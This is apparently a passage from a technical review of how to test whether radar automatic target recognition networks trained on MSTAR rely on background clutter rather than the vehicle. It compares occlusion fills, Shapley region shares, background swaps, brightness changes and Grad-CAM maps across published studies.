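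A larger experiment gives an idea of how strong the effect can be. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, while new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information was still in the image, but the original network couldn't use it. These numbers don't carry over to radar chips, because scattered missing pixels are not the same as a missing region. However, they show that accuracy can collapse almost completely when little information is lost, which is a reason not to read Belloni and colleagues' 34% for the target alone as proof that the network ignores the vehicle.

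Hooker and colleagues therefore recommend removing the pixels and retraining each time. They wanted to rank methods for finding important pixels. If a method works, a new network trained without the pixels it selected should do badly. The background-only and target-only controls apply the same idea to fixed regions.

Although the retrained network is not the original one, Hooker and colleagues argue that if its accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely useful to the original network too. If its accuracy stays high, the removed pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may contain the same information, as the vehicle and the ground often do on MSTAR.

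Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that the ranking method is also biased towards blurry maps. Processing a map without reference to the model often improved the map's score, even though such processing cannot add information about the model. An occlusion map that scores higher in this test is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

Another compromise is to train the network from the start on images with random parts missing, then test that same network on masked images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, removing half the patches during training made a ResNet's predictions much more stable under masking. Developers can do this while they are still designing a recognizer, but it doesn't help a tester who receives a finished one.

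### Is any fill neutral?

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven ways to fill the hidden parts of an image, including constant colours, random noise, local averages and fills that preserve part of the image's frequency content. None both removed the information in the image and produced a result that still resembled the training data to the network. The fills that removed more information produced images less like the training data. For most fills, the network assigned a class with high confidence even when the fill covered the entire image.

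The problem also occurs with audio. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) tested sound classifiers and found that replacing the whole recording with a fill produced a mix of answers characteristic of that fill.

Some researchers prefer inpainting, in which software fills the hidden area with plausible content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues that this keeps the image close to the training data, so the network's response should be more meaningful. The pathology guidance likewise recommends blurring or inpainting the area rather than blacking it out.

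Picard and colleagues object to having software fill in the removed part of an image, using the well-known example of a classifier that separates huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. If an experimenter removes the snow and the software paints in new snow, the cue is still there. If the experimenter removes the dog, the software fills the gap with snow and adds to the cue. Similarly, if a network recognized the BTR-70 in MSTAR by its patch of grass, replacing the grass with more of the same texture would leave the score high, and the grass would seem unimportant.

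This objection is decisive when the aim is to remove the ground, but weaker when the aim is to remove the vehicle. Replacing the BTR-70 with matching grass looks more natural than leaving a black hole, and a good repair leaves no silhouette. If the network still outputs "BTR-70", that answer can hardly have come from the vehicle, though it might have come from the shadow or from multipath echoes outside the mask. The extra grass may exaggerate the strength of the cue, but it cannot create a link between that grass and the BTR-70 that the network hasn't learned. The default-answer problem remains, so the tester still has to check how often other vehicles receive the same answer.

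The choice of fill also depends on the sensor. One that works on radar chips may be a bad choice for infrared images, and vice versa. Klotz and colleagues note that a zero has no physical meaning in a thermal image. If brighter means hotter, a black square represents an object far colder than anything around it.

Vision transformers can avoid the fill because they cut an image into patches and process each one as a separate item, so an experimenter can delete the patches that cover a region. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, a transformer that lost large parts of the image this way still spread its answers nearly evenly across the classes and often kept its original answer. The patches are coarse for radar chips. If a 128-pixel chip is enlarged to fit a transformer that takes 224-pixel images in 16-pixel patches, each patch is about 2.7 metres wide on the ground. Many patches at the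 edge of a vehicle would contain both vehicle and grass.

No fill is neutral, so the practical choice is to use several. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* did this with LIME, a method that hides many combinations of image segments and fits a simple model to the results. Across eight fill colours, the segments LIME marked as most important for a ResNet agreed hardly better than random choices. A conclusion about the ground is more trustworthy if it holds for black, noise and repaired grass than if it has been tested only with black.

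### Cues that hide one another

Even with a perfect fill, hiding one region can be misleading, because the effect depends on what else is visible. If a network can recognize a truck from either the vehicle or the ground alone, hiding just one of them doesn't affect recognition, so both look irrelevant. A network that needs both will fail when either is hidden, so each looks fully responsible.

Belloni and colleagues' overall scores resemble those of the network that needs both. With nothing hidden, the network scores 88 points above the 10% expected by chance. Hiding the target, the background and the shadow one at a time lowers the score by 71, 65 and 33 points, for a total of 169, nearly twice that margin. Showing one region at a time gives scores 24, 13 and 6 points above chance, for a total of 43, about half the margin.

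The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, solves the accounting problem. It treats the regions as players who join a game one after another, and credits each with its average contribution over all possible orders. Write *v* for the accuracy when certain regions are visible, with T for target, S for shadow, B for background and ∅ for a blank chip. The target's value is then

φ(T) = ⅓[*v*(T) − *v*(∅)] + ⅙[*v*(TS) − *v*(S)] + ⅙[*v*(TB) − *v*(B)] + ⅓[*v*(TSB) − *v*(SB)].

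The weights come from counting the six orders in which the three regions can appear. The target comes first in two of them, last in two, second after the shadow in one, and second after the background in one. The formulas for the shadow and the background follow the same pattern.

Belloni and colleagues did not compute Shapley values, but their scores include every number needed except the accuracy on a blank chip. The calculation below assumes that this accuracy is 10%. The entries are gains in percentage points.

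| Region | Gain when first | Gain when second | Gain when last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 24 | 17 after shadow, 42 after background | 71 | 41.5 |
| Background | 13 | 31 after target, 11 after shadow | 65 | 33.0 |
| Shadow | 6 | −1 after target, 4 after background | 33 | 13.5 |

The three values add up to 88, the difference between 10% and 98%. The target accounts for 47% of that total, the background for 38% and the shadow for 15%.

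The assumed 10% accuracy on blank chips makes little difference to the overall result. Every blank chip is the same image, so the network always assigns it the same class, and its accuracy equals that class's share of the test set. If that were the largest class, at about 18%, each region would lose 2.7 points and the regions' shares would barely change.

For a single class, the shares depend heavily on how the network labels a blank chip. It calls a blank chip "ZIL" either always or never. If never, the ZIL-131's background is worth 68 points and its target 6. If always, the background is worth 34 points and the target −28, because the network would then do worse on an isolated truck than on a blank chip. Anyone calculating shares by class should record the blank-chip answer, which takes one run of the network.

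The Shapley value also does not show how much the regions depend on one another. With the shadow hidden, target and background together add 18 points more than they add separately (65 − 34 − 23 + 10). With the shadow visible, the surplus is 54 points (98 − 33 − 27 + 16). The average, 36 points, is larger than the background's share. A network that combined vehicle and ground would produce such a surplus, but so would one that failed on any chip with a large black area, and the Shapley formula divides the surplus between the regions in both cases.

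### Region shares for eight networks

Li and colleagues designed their study around Shapley values from the start. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (2022) lists three decisions behind any such result: how to remove a region, which output to record and how to combine the records. Li and colleagues combine the records in the same way as the calculation above, but they fill the removed regions differently and record a different output.

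They filled hidden regions with noise, the absolute values of random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero. They chose noise that differed from target, shadow and clutter, and avoided black because it is too similar to shadow. The difference in fill may explain why the shadow receives at least 20% in all eight of their networks but only 15% in the calculation from Belloni and colleagues' black-filled chips, though the networks also differ.

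They recorded the score that the network gives the correct class before it converts scores into probabilities, rather than accuracy. This score can reveal effects too small to change the network's top answer, which accuracy would miss. If the correct class leads by 12 to 5 and hiding the ground lowers its score to 8, accuracy is unaffected but the score has fallen by a third. The disadvantage is that this score doesn't reflect how the other classes score. If a mask lowers all ten scores by the same amount, the answer and the probabilities stay the same, but the hidden region is still counted as having an effect.

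| Network | Background | Target | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31% | 41% | 28% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 33% | 38% | 29% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 34% | 33% | 33% | 95.8% |
| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ResNet34 | 39% | 35% | 26% | 95.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

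The most accurate network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, has the largest background share. AM-CNN, which was designed for radar, has the smallest and is only one point less accurate. Choosing between them by test accuracy would favour the network that relies more on the background. The shares also changed during training. In A-ConvNet, the background's share rose at first, so the network seems to have learned differences in the ground early on.

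In seven of the eight networks, target and background interacted more strongly than any other pair, as they do in Belloni and colleagues' scores. Noise and black are very different fills, so the agreement makes it less likely that black alone produced the pattern, but any large artificial patch might still produce it.

A region can also have a negative value, which means replacing it with noise raises the score of the correct class on average. Li and colleagues found this for the target itself when A-ConvNet classified the four vehicles that stand out least from their surroundings. They convert the values to shares by dividing each one by the sum of the absolute values. For example, values of 6, −2 and 4 become 50%, −17% and 33%. When some values are negative, the shares don't add up to 100%, so a share of 50% in one class needn't mean half of the total change.

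### What a share inherits from the fill

Shapley values are considered fair because there is only one way to divide the total among the regions that meets a short list of reasonable conditions. This guarantee applies only after someone has defined the score for each combination of visible regions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that researchers define this score in many ways and get very different results. They proposed Baseline Shapley, the version Li and colleagues use, which replaces every missing part with a fixed fill. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) also warns that the removal method can change the values significantly, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that a neutral fill may not exist.

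The fill affects every term in the formula except *v*(TSB), the score on the whole chip. If black ground makes a network classify the chip as "D7", the background receives credit for preventing that mistake, even if the network never used the grass to tell vehicles apart. Averaging over the orders cannot remove this error, because the same fill appears in all of them. Li and colleagues found that neither zeros nor noise gave a blank-chip score of zero for all classes, and that the total to be divided varied with the network, the class and the fill. They therefore report ratios, which put the networks on a common scale but do not remove the effect of the fill.

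Even comparing networks under the same fill assumes that the fill disturbs each of them to a similar degree. ConvNeXt-Tiny's 50% means the ground accounts for half of the change in the correct class's score as the real chip replaces the noise. That figure does not predict how often the network would fail on different grass.

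## Does the answer change when the same target is placed on different ground?

In a background swap, an experimenter puts the same vehicle on other ground and runs the network again to find out how often it fails on different grass. The vehicle's pixels don't change, so an answer that depends only on them shouldn't change either. Because the new ground comes from real radar images, the chip resembles the training images more than a chip with a black or noisy area does.

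1. Segment the chip, marking which pixels belong to the target and its shadow.
2. Remove everything else.
3. Paste the target and shadow onto ground from another place, preferably imaged by the same radar at a similar depression angle.
4. Blend the edges, or leave a hard cut.
5. Run the finished network on the original chip and on the pasted one, and count the answers that changed.

The change in accuracy can understate how many answers changed. If 10 answers in 100 go from right to wrong and 4 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 6 points although 14 answers changed. The difference is small on MSTAR, where a network that starts at 99% accuracy has almost no wrong answers that could become right.

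The network's wrong answers can also show whether it relies on the ground. When a T-72 is pasted onto the BTR-70's grass, about one in nine mistakes should be "BTR-70" if the mistakes are unrelated to the ground, since there are nine wrong classes. A much higher rate would mean that the network is using the grass to choose its answer.

### Separating the ground from the pasting

A swapped chip has new ground, but it has also been cut and pasted, which could itself change the recognizer's answer. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated the two effects in photographs. They used a segmentation algorithm to cut out objects from nine broad ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. They then pasted each object onto a background from another photograph of the same class, and onto one from a random class. Both versions are pasted, so the difference in accuracy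 between them is due to the background.

Suppose a network scores 97% on untouched images, 90% when targets are pasted onto backgrounds from the same class, and 75% when they are pasted onto backgrounds from random classes. The background effect is 90 − 75 = 15 points, and the other 7 points of the drop are due to pasting. Without the same-class test, the experimenter would attribute the whole 22-point drop to the background.

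The correction can be large. Xiao and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 models, one trained only on the nine classes and the other on all of ImageNet.

| Training data | Untouched | Same-class background | Random-class background | Loss from pasting | Loss from background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 6.4 | 14.3 |
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 13.9 | 6.0 |

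Both networks lose about 20 points when the background is swapped, but the control shows that the background accounts for most of the loss in one network and less than a third of it in the other. Without the control, the two networks would appear about equally dependent on the background.

The subtraction is approximate. A same-class background still differs from the original, so some of the "pasting" loss may come from odd combinations, such as a lapdog in a snowfield. A random-class background also comes from the right class one time in nine, which makes the background effect look slightly smaller. When Xiao and colleagues always took the background from a different class, the network trained on nine classes scored 71.2%, which is 18.7 points lower than with same-class backgrounds. The cut-out can also keep a fringe of its old background, which preserves the old cue in both versions.

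The choice of new background matters too. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that caused a network to output the background's class instead of the object's. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), another study of photographs, reports that recognition declines steadily as the new background becomes less related to the object. A recognizer can therefore score well on average across mild swaps and still fail on some kinds of ground.

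In MSTAR, the same-class version would use ground from another chip of the same vehicle, which usually shows the same patch of grass. The vehicle in that chip has to be removed first. To remove objects from their images, Xiao and colleagues repeated a strip of clean background across the image. The repetition looks artificial, but it affects the same-class and random-class versions equally. They avoided inpainting because it might fill a gap in a flower with an insect. A generator trained on MSTAR could likewise restore the grass that originally surrounded a vehicle.

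### Swaps on radar chips

Published radar studies that swap the background mostly use ground from MSTAR itself, which includes about 100 large images of countryside and buildings without the target vehicles. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these scenes have the same 30-centimetre resolution as the vehicle chips and a viewing angle of 15 to 16 degrees, close to that of the standard test chips.

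In *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* (2023), Geng, Xu and colleagues cut the scenes into 1,159 chips and selected 175 as new backgrounds. They used the SARbake outlines to place five vehicle types on these backgrounds. Four networks that scored 98% to 99.8% on the original vehicle images fell to 38.6%, 54.2%, 54.7% and 55.2%, where chance is about 20%. Geng and colleagues summarize these results as 50% to 60%, and Shaya repeats that range, but the smallest network scored 38.6%.

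About four fifths of the 1,159 ground chips contain an isolated object or an edge, such as a small building, a tree, a road or a stream. If the 175 selected chips have a similar mix, the test not only replaced the grass the network was trained on but usually also put a new object beside the vehicle. Even a recognizer that hadn't learned the shortcut might make errors when the vehicle is next to a bright building. Pasting the vehicles onto plain grass from elsewhere would test the shortcut more directly.

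Geng and colleagues also tested whether a system could reject vehicles it had not been trained on. They left the M1 tank out of training and set a threshold that accepted 95% of the known vehicles. The system then rejected 98.7% of the M1 chips. When they swapped the ground under the known vehicles and reset the threshold to accept 95% of them again, the system rejected only 20.6% of the M1 chips. The new ground had made known vehicles look about as unfamiliar to the system as the M1, although the cut edges may have contributed.

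Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, tested six networks on all ten MSTAR classes. Accuracy started at 96% to 98% and fell by 47.6 to 72.7 points when the targets were placed on ground from the large scenes. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *IRASNet*, found far smaller losses with networks trained on simulated chips from SAMPLE, a US Air Force data set that pairs real radar chips with simulations of the same views. They tested the networks on the real vehicles, pasted onto rural and urban MSTAR scenes.

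Both groups also kept the same ground but made it 3 decibels darker or brighter. The table gives the points of accuracy lost in each test.

| Network or method | Training chips | Different ground | Darker ground | Brighter ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | Real | 47.6 | 32.1 | 50.8 |
| AM-CNN | Real | 48.9 | 23.8 | 34.6 |
| MVGGNet | Real | 69.7 | 63.1 | 72.7 |
| ResNet18 | Real | 56.7 | 34.8 | 51.0 |
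| ShuffleNetV2 | Real | 72.7 | 55.3 | 68.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | Real | 64.8 | 36.4 | 54.4 |
| DANN | Simulated | 5.0 | 1.3 | 26.9 |
| CFA | Simulated | 1.5 | −0.2 | 41.0 |
| HDANet | Simulated | 1.2 | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| IRASNet | Simulated | 2.6 | 0.2 | 25.6 |

The rows for real chips come from Peng and colleagues, and those for simulated chips come from Jang and colleagues. The four methods in the lower rows try to make a network less sensitive to clutter or to differences between data sets. CFA is the method Peng and colleagues proposed. Jang and colleagues give DANN's accuracy on the new ground as 86.5% in one place and 89.2% in another, so DANN's loss may be closer to 2 points. An ordinary ResNet trained on the same simulations lost 6 points.

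The training data probably explain most of the contrast. In real MSTAR chips, the ground predicts the class. Kim and colleagues explain that the ground in SAMPLE's simulations is a uniform random rough surface, which should give a network little to associate with any one vehicle. Jang and colleagues also trained on altered copies of the simulations, which may have made their networks less sensitive to clutter in general.

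Geng, Peng and Jang and their colleagues all left out the same-class control. They took their new ground from scenes that belong to no vehicle class, so the effect of pasting cannot be separated from the effect of the background in their results. Jang and colleagues' results do give indirect evidence. They pasted real vehicles onto the same collection of scenes and lost only a few points, so cutting and pasting doesn't necessarily ruin a radar chip. Most of the 48 to 73 points in Peng and colleagues' results therefore probably come from the ground. This evidence is not conclusive, because the altered training copies may also have taught Jang and colleagues' networks to tolerate cut edges.

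In five of Peng and colleagues' six networks, real ground lowered accuracy more than random noise did. A-ConvNet, for example, lost 47.6 points with real ground and 27.7 with noise. Real ground can resemble the patch where another vehicle stood and so suggest the wrong class, which is less likely with noise. The noise may also have been closer to the original ground in brightness.

### What a pasted radar chip gets wrong

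Pasting moves a vehicle's pixels, but a radar image also depends on how the vehicle and the ground interact.

The shadow has to move with the vehicle, and all three groups kept it. But its outline was formed on flat grassland. The same vehicle would cast a longer shadow on ground that slopes away from the radar, and a bush in the shadow would break its outline. Trees in the new scene also cast shadows away from the radar, so if the experimenter rotates the ground for more variety, their shadows will point in a different direction from the vehicle's.

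Brightness can also reveal that a shadow was pasted in. The standard tool for converting MSTAR data to JPEG stretches the brightness of each image separately, so a shadow cut from one image may be lighter or darker than the real shadows in another, unless the experimenter works from the raw data and uses one scale for both.

Speckle makes it hard to join the edges of a target to a new background. This grainy pattern in radar images arises because many small echoes within one pixel add up or cancel out. At the edge of a vehicle, a pixel mixes echoes from metal and grass. Echoes from strong reflectors also spread into neighbouring pixels, so cutting along the outline removes part of this spread and leaves an abrupt change where a real image has none.

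Blending softens the cut but introduces another error. When a pixel on the edge is the plain average of an old ground value and a new one, and the two vary independently and by the same amount, the average varies only 71% as much (1/√2). Every vehicle is then surrounded by a thin band of unusually smooth ground, which a network could detect even if a person couldn't. The experimenter can avoid this by mixing the complex radar values, which include the phase of the echo, with weights whose squares add up to one. This requires the raw data, since JPEG images contain no phase.

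A pasted vehicle also keeps the radar echoes between it and its old ground. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) studied these echoes in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*. They simulated radar images of the ten MSTAR vehicles on 30 ground surfaces, trained networks on them and tested the networks on real MSTAR chips. Networks trained without echoes between vehicle and ground reached about 78% accuracy. Simulating perfectly flat ground gave about 79%, and most of the rough surfaces gave 85% to 86%.

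Rough ground therefore changes the vehicle's own signature enough to affect recognition, and swapping the background in an image does not reproduce that change. A network could pass every swap test and still fail when the vehicle actually moves to different ground, even if it uses no background shortcut.

Errors in the cut-out can bias the result in either direction. Unnatural edges, and vehicle parts lost outside a tight outline, make a network look more dependent on the ground than it is. Grass left inside a loose outline, and echoes from the old ground, make it look less dependent because they preserve the original cue. The same-class control accounts for the edges and lost parts, which affect both versions, but it cannot remove the original cue from the cut-out.

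### Changing only the brightness of the ground

A milder intervention leaves every pixel in place and multiplies the background by a constant. It involves no new texture and no foreign objects. Li and colleagues used it to even out the signal-to-clutter ratios of MSTAR's classes. If a chip's ratio is *R* decibels and the experimenter wants *R*′, each background pixel is multiplied by

α = 10^((*R* − *R*′)/20),

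and the target and shadow stay as they are. To lower the ratio from 17 to 12 decibels, α is 10^(5/20), or about 1.78, so a background pixel with a value of 50 becomes 89.

Li and colleagues drew *R*′ at random between 11 and 14 decibels for each chip. The background's Shapley share then fell, but it remained substantial in the larger networks.

Size may not be the only reason. The eight networks ranged from 0.3 million to 27.8 million adjustable parameters, but they also differed in design, and the largest ones had first been trained on photographs. That earlier training probably did not cause the reliance on the ground, because Li and colleagues found that it reduced the reliance in ConvNeXt-Tiny, the largest of the eight, and raised that network's test accuracy from 55% to 98%.

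Li and colleagues changed the data, while Peng and Jang and their colleagues changed the background brightness of test chips given to trained networks. A shift of 3 decibels multiplies that brightness by 1.41 or 0.71. Darkening the ground lowered accuracy by 24 to 63 points in the six networks trained on real MSTAR chips, but by at most about 3 points in those trained on simulations. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, since the vehicle's pixels were unchanged and darker ground should, if anything, make the vehicle stand out more and be easier to recognize.

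A loss of accuracy on brighter ground is harder to interpret. The simulation-trained networks lost 26 to 41 points of accuracy there, although their training data gave them little reason to link brightness with class. Bright clutter can mask a vehicle's weaker echoes, which would reduce any recognizer's accuracy. A loss on brighter ground is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut unless the network also loses accuracy on darker ground.

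Geng and colleagues found a related effect in the JPEG files that many researchers use. In the images taken at 30 degrees, the ground around the BRDM-2 is much brighter than the ground around the 2S1. A network tested on images of these vehicles and the ZSU-23-4 reached 97.2% accuracy, but only 65.3% on versions that the researchers had made from the raw data with balanced contrast. A network trained on balanced images reached 88.5%, so those images still contained most of the information needed to tell the vehicles apart. But balancing also alters the vehicle, so the change in background may not explain the whole 32-point drop.

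Researchers can also add a background cue deliberately to check that a test detects it. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes an experiment on eight MSTAR classes that added class-dependent speckle to the background and left the targets unchanged. A model trained on these chips scored 99.86% on test chips with the same speckle and 82.18% on clean chips. The experiment involved no cutting or pasting, so the drop of nearly 18 points came from the background alone. The score on clean chips may still partly depend on MSTAR's original background cue, which those chips also contain.

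### When the swap becomes part of the training

Swapping backgrounds during training can also reduce a network's reliance on them. If each vehicle appears on many kinds of ground, the ground no longer predicts the class, so learning it does not help the network classify vehicles. Geng and colleagues used separate sets of backgrounds for training and testing. After training on swapped chips, their four networks were 87.1% to 97.5% accurate on swapped test chips. With two new backgrounds per training chip, the range was 92.5% to 98.4%.

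Those scores show that the networks learned to handle pasted chips, but not necessarily that they learned to ignore the ground. The two pools contained different ground, but the chips in both were made from the same scenes and outlines, using the same pasting method. Cutting out a vehicle with a hard edge also makes its silhouette sharper than it is in a real image. A network can learn to use that sharper silhouette, which would help it on every pasted test chip but not on real ones.

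Xiao and colleagues checked for this in photographs. A network trained on random-class backgrounds scored 71.5% on random-class test images and 71.3% on same-class ones, so the background effect had disappeared. It scored 73.2% on untouched photographs, so it did not depend on the cut edges. But a network trained on ordinary photographs scored 86.0% on the same untouched test. Part of that lead of almost 13 points probably came from backgrounds that do tend to appear with certain objects.

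Peng and colleagues used background swaps that differed more between training and testing. They trained on vehicles surrounded by black or noise, and penalized the network when its internal features differed between the original chip and the altered one. They then tested on vehicles placed on real ground, which they had not used as a replacement in training. Accuracy losses fell from 48–73 points to less than 5 in all six networks. Training with only black or only noise worked less well, by more than 37 points in one comparison.

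Even so, when Peng and colleagues made the ground 3 decibels brighter, the three networks designed for photographs lost 17.5, 19.8 and 21.5 points, while the three designed for radar lost less than 5. The swap test alone would not have shown most of this difference.

Segmentation can make a swap test meaningless. Peng and colleagues also trained a ResNet18 on vehicles with the ground removed, and used the SARbake outlines to remove the ground from the test chips as well. The network necessarily lost no points on new ground, because the researchers had used the same outlines to paste that ground in. A fielded system has no such outlines and must find the vehicle's edge itself. When the researchers used an automatic segmentation method instead, the network lost 40.9 points on new ground. Although the classifier no longer received the whole background, the segmentation step still depended on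 it.

A network trained on swaps must therefore be tested on something its training did not imitate. One easy test is to shift the brightness, if brightness was not varied in training. Another is to show the network only the background, as Xiao and colleagues did. Their swap-trained network scored about 15%, where chance is 11%. Neither test reproduces the echoes between a vehicle and new ground, so testing their effect requires unedited images from another location. Shaya proposes comparing pasting with other remedies by how well each works after a real change of scene.

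## What have saliency and Grad-CAM maps shown about target recognizers?

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, scores each pixel or region of a chip by its supposed importance to the model's answer. Researchers usually display it as a heatmap, with red for the highest scores and blue for the lowest. Occlusion maps are one kind, but most others use gradients, which show how the class score responds to small changes inside the network or in the image. Gradient maps are easy to make for any trained network because they don't require outlining the vehicle or pasting in different ground. However, researchers using them on MSTAR have reached opposite conclusions about the background.

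### From a gradient to a heatmap

The simplest saliency map uses the plain gradient. Each pixel *i* gets the value |∂*f* / ∂*x*ᵢ|, where *f* is the score for a class and *x*ᵢ is the pixel's brightness. One backward pass through the network computes this value for all 16,384 pixels.

The plain gradient measures how fast the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker, not how much the pixel contributes to the score. Suppose brightening a corner of a turret raises the score until the corner's brightness reaches 50, and has no effect after that. If the corner's actual brightness is 200, the gradient there is zero, even though removing the corner would lower the score.

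Integrated gradients avoid this problem by comparing the chip with a reference image:

1. Choose a reference image *x*′, often an entirely black one.
2. Make a series of images that change gradually from the reference to the chip.
3. Compute each pixel's gradient in every image of the series, and average it.
4. Multiply the average by the difference between the pixel's value in the chip and in the reference.

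As a formula, the value for pixel *i* is

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα.

The turret corner now receives credit, because its gradient was above zero for the first quarter of the path. The values of all pixels add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), the class score for the chip minus the score for the black image. If those scores are 12 and 2, the values add up to 10, and a researcher can calculate how much of that total comes from pixels on the vehicle and how much from pixels on the ground.

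The reference image affects the result just as a fill value does. With a black reference, the first factor in the formula is the pixel's brightness. A vehicle pixel with a value of 200 receives ten times as much credit as a grass pixel with a value of 20 when their average gradients are equal, and a shadow pixel receives almost none. In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) warn about this effect on shadows. They suggest three alternatives, including the plain gradient and "Input×Gradient", which multiplies the plain gradient by the pixel's value. Input×Gradient is a doubtful choice, because multiplying by a value near zero removes the shadow again.

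Grad-CAM works on the network's internal features instead of on pixels. A convolutional network computes many feature maps, which are grids that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Write *A*ᵏᵢⱼ for the value of feature map *k* at row *i* and column *j*, *S* for the class score, and *Z* for the number of cells in the grid. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, its average gradient:

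αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*S* / ∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ.

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero:

*H*ᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ *A*ᵏᵢⱼ).

For example, suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 4 and 5 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. A cell where their values are 1 and 6 gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.7, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. The heatmap therefore leaves out regions that count against the class. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the chip.

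### How fine is a Grad-CAM map?

Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to one of the network's last layers, where the features are most closely tied to the classes but the grid is small. Many standard networks halve the image's width five times, leaving it at 1/32 of the original. *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows this for VGG16, which reduces a 128-pixel chip to a 4-by-4 grid.

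Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 9.6 metres on a side at MSTAR's resolution, which is about the length of a vehicle. Four cells meet at the centre of the chip, so a centred vehicle lies partly in each. The four cells cover 64 by 64 pixels, and even a vehicle that filled a 32-pixel square would take up only a quarter of that area, with shadow and ground filling the rest.

The enlarged heatmap looks much more detailed than this, but interpolating 16 numbers into 16,384 adds no information about where the useful pixels are. Each cell also depends on more of the image than the square it covers. In VGG16, one cell of the last grid can depend on an area 212 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole chip. A red patch over the vehicle could therefore partly reflect the grass around it.

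Grid size also complicates comparisons between networks. Cui and colleagues made maps for VGG16, ResNet18 and a small network of their own, whose last grid they draw as 8 by 8. They blacked out everything outside the highlighted area and reported the loss of confidence, first on its own and then multiplied by the highlighted share of the chip. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an estimate of that share. With Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients differently, the estimate is about 12% for VGG16, 30% for ResNet18 and 4% for the small network.

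Cui and colleagues suggest that the small network concentrates on the target because a shallow design suits radar images, which have little texture. That may be true, but the small network's map is an 8 by 8 grid, and each cell covers a quarter of the area of a cell in the 4 by 4 grids of VGG16 and ResNet18. Its highlighted patch could therefore be smaller even if the networks used the same pixels. Grid size can't explain why VGG16's maps were mostly on the target while ResNet18's also covered the shadow and surrounding ground, since both networks end at 4 by 4.

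An earlier layer would give a finer map, but its features are less specific to the class. Cui and colleagues found scattered highlights in the early layers of all three networks and more compact ones in the later layers.

### Opposite conclusions from the same data set

Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM on MSTAR in *On the Importance of Visual Explanation and Segmentation for SAR ATR Using Deep Learning* (2018). According to Shaya, their convolutional network was 97.6% accurate, and they concluded from its maps that it relied on clutter for 6 of the 10 classes.

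By contrast, Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022), of the Fraunhofer Institute for High Frequency Physics and Radar Techniques, concluded from Grad-CAM maps that their network used only the target, not the clutter. They acknowledged earlier findings that clutter alone was enough to classify MSTAR targets. They also applied LIME and SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values for parts of an image.

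Both conclusions could be correct, because they concern different networks. The eight networks that Li and colleagues compared differed widely in how much they relied on the background. How the images are prepared also matters. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* notes that researchers crop or segment MSTAR chips in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. The methods it lists use chips 64, 88 or 128 pixels wide, and the smallest contain only a quarter of the original area. Li and colleagues also found that enhancing the chips' contrast made A-ConvNet rely less on clutter.

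The conclusions also depend on how people judge the maps. To count the classes for which a network relies on clutter, researchers must decide how much of the highlight may fall outside the vehicle, and how many chips must exceed that limit. It isn't clear which of these differences explains the two studies' different conclusions.

Panati and colleagues' claim is the harder one to support with a heatmap, because a heatmap shows where the scores are highest but not their total over a region. If a vehicle covers 400 pixels with a score of 10 each, and the ground covers 14,000 pixels with a score of 0.3 each, the ground's total is 4,200 and the vehicle's is 4,000. Yet the ground appears uniformly blue on the heatmap, because each of its pixels has only 3% of the maximum score. A cue in the texture of a field would probably be spread out like this.

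Other evidence also suggests that clutter probably played some role. Peng and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the six networks that had lost accuracy when the ground became darker. When these networks were trained on unaltered chips, the background's share was above 20%, and in ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV2 it was larger than the target's. Training on altered backgrounds lowered the background's share to less than 10% in all six. The researchers' maps also showed less emphasis on clutter after the new training. These maps are more convincing than most because the researchers had also changed the ground and recorded the effect on the networks' answers.

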